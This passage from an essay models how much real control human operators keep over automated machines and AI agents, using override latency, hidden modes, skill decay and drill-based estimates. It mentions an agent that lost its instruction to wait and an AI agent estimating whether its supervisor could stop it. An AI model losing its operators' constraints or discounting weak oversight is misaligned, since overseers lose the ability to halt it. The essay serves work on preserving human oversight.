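The third row is closest to what Sarter and colleagues found when they tracked airline pilots' eyes. In that row the operator scores slightly below 1, the score for a single button that always does the same thing. An engineer who takes the indicator's accuracy from its specification will get the second row, and has to watch operators at work to learn that the third is correct.

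Reading an indicator also takes time. Suppose that, for the invented operator with the 10-second window, each command has its intended effect in only one of two equally likely modes. Without checking the mode, the operator responds in time 30 per cent of the time and is right on half of those occasions, so the chance of success is 15 per cent. Checking takes 2 seconds, which cuts the chance of responding in time to 17 per cent but makes 90 per cent of those responses right, so the chance of success is still 15 per cent. With a 30-second window, checking raises it from 48 per cent to 84. A display that would help a lot in a slow process can be no help in a fast one, so engineers cannot score opacity and time separately and then add the results.

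A designer can also remove the hidden mode, rather than display it, by having the machine commit to one behaviour. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version of the measure models a person who plans as though the machine will take the worst action it has not ruled out. They do not claim that people think this way, but chose the assumption because it gives a machine that maximises the score a reason to make promises, such as to label its buttons properly or to react to certain words in certain ways. With the two buttons, a binding promise to stay in one mode is worth a full bit. The later version reaches the same conclusion with a different argument, and proves that a perfectly rational person never loses when the machine commits to what it was going to do anyway.

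Real people may forget the promise, and software may lose it, as Yue's agent lost its instruction to wait. A promise raises an operator's score only if something the machine cannot alter or forget keeps it in force.

### Skill as part of the state

The decayed-skill row in the invented operator's table compares two moments. It does not show how the operator's skill decayed between them, or that the automation caused the decay. To include both, the engineer has to treat skill as something that changes while the machine is running.

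Gan and Gan model next period's skill as whatever survives from this period plus whatever practice and training add. Without practice or training, only the surviving skill remains. They cite a 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which found that unused skills fade faster in cognitive tasks and tasks that need accuracy than in physical ones. Supervisors' work is mostly diagnosis, so their unused skills should fade at the faster rate.

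Suppose each month without practice increases the invented operator's median time by 5 per cent, a guess made for the arithmetic.

| Months without practice | Median time required | Chance with a 10 s window | Score | Chance with a 30 s window | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 s | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.95 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 15.0 s | 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.92 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 17.4 s | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 11.8 |
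| 12 | 23.3 s | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 7.6 |

After six months, the operator with the short window has lost four-fifths of the score and the operator with the long window less than a fifth, although both have lost the same amount of skill. Spare time reduces the effect of skill decay on the score, so a company that cannot afford frequent drills may find it cheaper to slow the machine down.

The formula for individual power can account for lost skill without any change. In Heitzig and Potham's framework, the person's behaviour may depend on the current state of the world, which the machine's past actions help determine. An engineer can therefore include "months since last practice" in the state, alongside the position of the valves. Their full objective also adds up power over future steps, so a machine following it would take the later loss into account when deciding whether to do all of this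 month's routine work itself, and might hand some of it back. If the engineer left skill out of the state, the same machine would take into account only the convenience of doing the work itself.

Some US regulators already use recent practice as a crude measure of skill, according to Gan and Gan. To stay active, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, and anyone who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days. These rules don't measure the skill that practice preserves. Haslbeck's long-haul captains averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days, which would easily have satisfied the US pilot rule, but they flew less accurately than colleagues who landed more often.

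An operator who has lost some skill can partly make up for it with caution. In Gan and Gan's illustration, staff with the best checker detect 21.5 per cent of errors when it first fails, assuming they wrongly reject 5 per cent of good work. If they wrongly reject 20 per cent instead, they detect 50.6 per cent of errors without extra training. On the score, an operator who stops the machine whenever in doubt becomes more likely to attain "stop" and less likely to attain "carry on". Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unnecessary stop does, and Knight Capital's technicians had no rule for judging that.

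### Where the numbers would come from

Engineers can measure two of the inputs without volunteers. They can calculate the time budget from how the process behaves, as nuclear engineers do for the NRC's tests. They can find the override latency by sending stop commands at random moments and recording when the machine stops. They need to keep every delay, not just the average. If an agent stops at once half the time and after 5 seconds the other half, the invented operator's chance is midway between 0.30 and 0.03, or about 0.17, whereas a constant delay of 2.5 seconds would give 0.14.

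The time required has to be estimated from how long people take. *InSight-R* (2025), a framework for finding where control-room interfaces put operators at risk, follows a US nuclear industry method called IDHEAS-ECA, which recommends a log-normal curve with a spread of 0.28. Under this method, an engineer who knows only the time within which 95 per cent of crews finish can divide it by 1.585 to get the median. For the invented operator, a 95 per cent time of 20.6 seconds would give a median of 13 seconds.

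A spread of 0.28 is much narrower than the invented operator's 0.5. Using it would cut the chance of meeting the 10-second deadline from 0.30 to 0.17 and raise the chance of meeting the 30-second one to more than 0.99. Trained crews following written procedures probably vary less than drivers or users of AI agents, so 0.28 may be too narrow for most other operators. If so, a designer who uses it for them would underestimate their chance of meeting short deadlines and overestimate their chance of meeting deadlines somewhat longer than the median.

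Drills are better than borrowed figures, but the engineer needs many of them. If an operator succeeds in 6 drills out of 20, the true probability of success could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.54. Recording how long each response took, and not only whether it beat the deadline, narrows the range to roughly 0.17 to 0.47 if the spread of response times is already known. Timings also let the engineer estimate the chance of success in a different time window without new drills, but these estimates are limited because people slow down when they have more time. In the studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, drivers used 40 to 50 per cent of the time they had. The 0.95 for the 30-second window is therefore probably a little high.

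If an engineer estimates a probability *p* from *n* drills, the squared estimate is too large on average by *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With only five drills per command, the automated operator's average measured score would be 2.1 instead of 1.4, while the manual operator's would hardly change. Small tests therefore make unreliable designs look better than they are. Subtracting *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1) from each squared estimate, using the measured value of *p*, removes the bias. Testing also takes longer when there are more commands, since twenty drills per command would take 80 sessions for the manual panel and 320 for the automated one.

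Simulator times may not carry over to real emergencies. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) compared timings from a full-scale nuclear simulator with an older model of response times. The timings supported the model's basic framework but cast doubt on how it estimated the median, and the results were very sensitive to how the analyst classified the operators' behaviour. The NRC used operators' requalification examinations on simulators to check a method for predicting human error, and warned readers of its report not to draw any direct inference from it about real accidents. Where no drill is possible, engineers can ask experts. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory included a small exercise in collecting expert judgements in its NRC-funded work on how to determine the probability that an action requires more time than is available.

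Timing alone doesn't measure skill at diagnosis, so Gan and Gan propose testing people on cases that contain planted errors, with the usual automatic help switched off. They score the results with the sensitivity index from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors detected) − *z*(share of good cases wrongly rejected),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Its purpose is to separate skill from caution. A reviewer who detects 50 per cent of errors with 5 per cent false alarms has a *d′* of 1.645, and so does one who detects 79 per cent with 20 per cent false alarms. The second reviewer rejects more work but does not see any more clearly.

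Researchers can estimate how fast skill fades by repeating the test after some months and comparing each person's score with their previous score and recorded practice. The tests have to be large, because with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases the measurement error is more than twice the loss of skill that Gan and Gan's illustration predicts for one period. Noise in the first test also makes skill seem to fade faster than it does, which Gan and Gan correct by scoring two halves of the cases separately. The method also depends on someone keeping practice records. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

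To measure opacity, a trainer can freeze a simulator at random moments and ask the operator which mode is active. Logs of real use can also show how often operators opened the relevant display, but not whether they understood it.

Nobody can drill an operator on every goal a person might have, so the alternative is to simulate the operator. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) show in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* how an engineer could write human limits into a program. They trained software agents to fly a simulated lunar lander under delays taken from research on people. The agents need 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what they see, 60 to 80 to move, and 120 to 150 to recover before acting again. These delays vary from moment to moment and have a long tail. The agents also can't detect small changes in speed or tilt, so they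 don't notice a slow drift until it has added up, which is a simple form of opacity.

Simmons and colleagues report preliminary evidence that these agents play more like people than unconstrained agents do, but they had not yet run their planned study with human partners. The agents' delays add up to about a third of a second. That may suit a game of reflexes, but the invented operator spends most of the 13 seconds working out what has happened, and nobody has an equally well-tested set of constants for that.

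### Objections to counting only usable options

A score like this describes the operator who took the test, not the machine, and automation can increase one operator's control while reducing another's. *Modelling and Using Response Times in Online Courses (2018)* separates the typical time for a task from a multiplier for each person. If the typical time is 13 seconds, someone with a multiplier of 0.7 has a median of 9.1 seconds, meets the 10-second deadline 57 per cent of the time and scores 5.2 with the automated panel. Someone with a multiplier of 1.4 has a median of 18.2 seconds and scores 0.2. If manual work scores 3.6 for both, automation gives the first person more control and takes nearly all of it away from the second.

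The average of the two scores is 2.7, which describes neither of them. A designer could publish the score for a slow operator, such as one slower than 90 per cent of the people who will use the machine, and say who was tested, since a company could otherwise raise its score by testing only its best staff. A measure of control still has to depend on the person because control does, and formal options look more objective only because they leave the person out.

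A stronger objection is that an option can have value even if nobody could use it well, because the threat of its use may change what other people do. Suppose a contractor who maintains the machine could save $10,000 by skipping a check, but would lose $100,000 if the operator noticed the fault and halted the machine in time. Skipping the check pays only if the operator would succeed less than 10 per cent of the time. The automated operator, who succeeds 30 per cent of the time, therefore deters the contractor. The operator with decayed skill, at 12 per cent, barely does, and the one with the 5-second latency, at 3 per cent, does not. A 30 per cent chance of success gets a poor score, but here it deters the contractor as well as a 95 per cent chance would.

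The formula can allow for this if the model includes the contractor's reaction. Individual power depends on how likely a goal is to come about, given how everyone in the model behaves, so a check that the contractor performs out of fear counts towards the operator's power like any other success. The engineer would need to know what the contractor believes, because an unusable stop button deters only people who think it works. It has no effect on a machine that has no model of its operator. MCAS, for example, would have pushed the nose down whatever the pilots were able to do. An AI agent that could estimate its supervisor's chances of success might be deterred, but it would have little reason to be if the supervisor succeeded only 3 per cent of the time.

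The strongest objection to a simple count of usable commands is that people often delegate a job because it gives them more control over the result. Suppose the invented operator can tell the automated machine in advance which of 16 outcomes to aim for, and the machine delivers it 98 per cent of the time. The operator's score is 15.4, more than four times the manual score, although the operator does nothing after giving the instruction.

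The measure already accounts for this because it counts goals attained, not buttons pressed. Heitzig and Potham describe a machine with a few buttons, each labelled with a complete description of how the machine would behave. The machine chooses which behaviours to offer so that one of them comes close to whatever the person wants. This panel scores high on the measure, but a designer who counted only usable commands would reject it because it has few.

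But a score that includes the machine's help barely depends on whether the operator could cope without it. If the operator steps in during the 2 per cent of cases where the machine goes wrong, and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the score rises from 15.4 to 15.6. If the operator has the 5-second latency and succeeds 3 per cent of the time, it stays at 15.4. Gan and Gan find the same pattern in their illustration. The organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors averaged over a long period, but 41.3 per cent while the checker is out of action. The organisation with the worst checker misses 15.0 per cent on average and 23.0 per cent while it is out of action.

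Designers can deal with this by calculating the score twice, once with the machine working and once from the moment it fails. For the delegating operator, the two scores would be 15.4 and 1.4. Designers can also set a separate minimum for the second score. Gan and Gan point out that this has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of how often the machine will fail, which an organisation can seldom learn from its own history.
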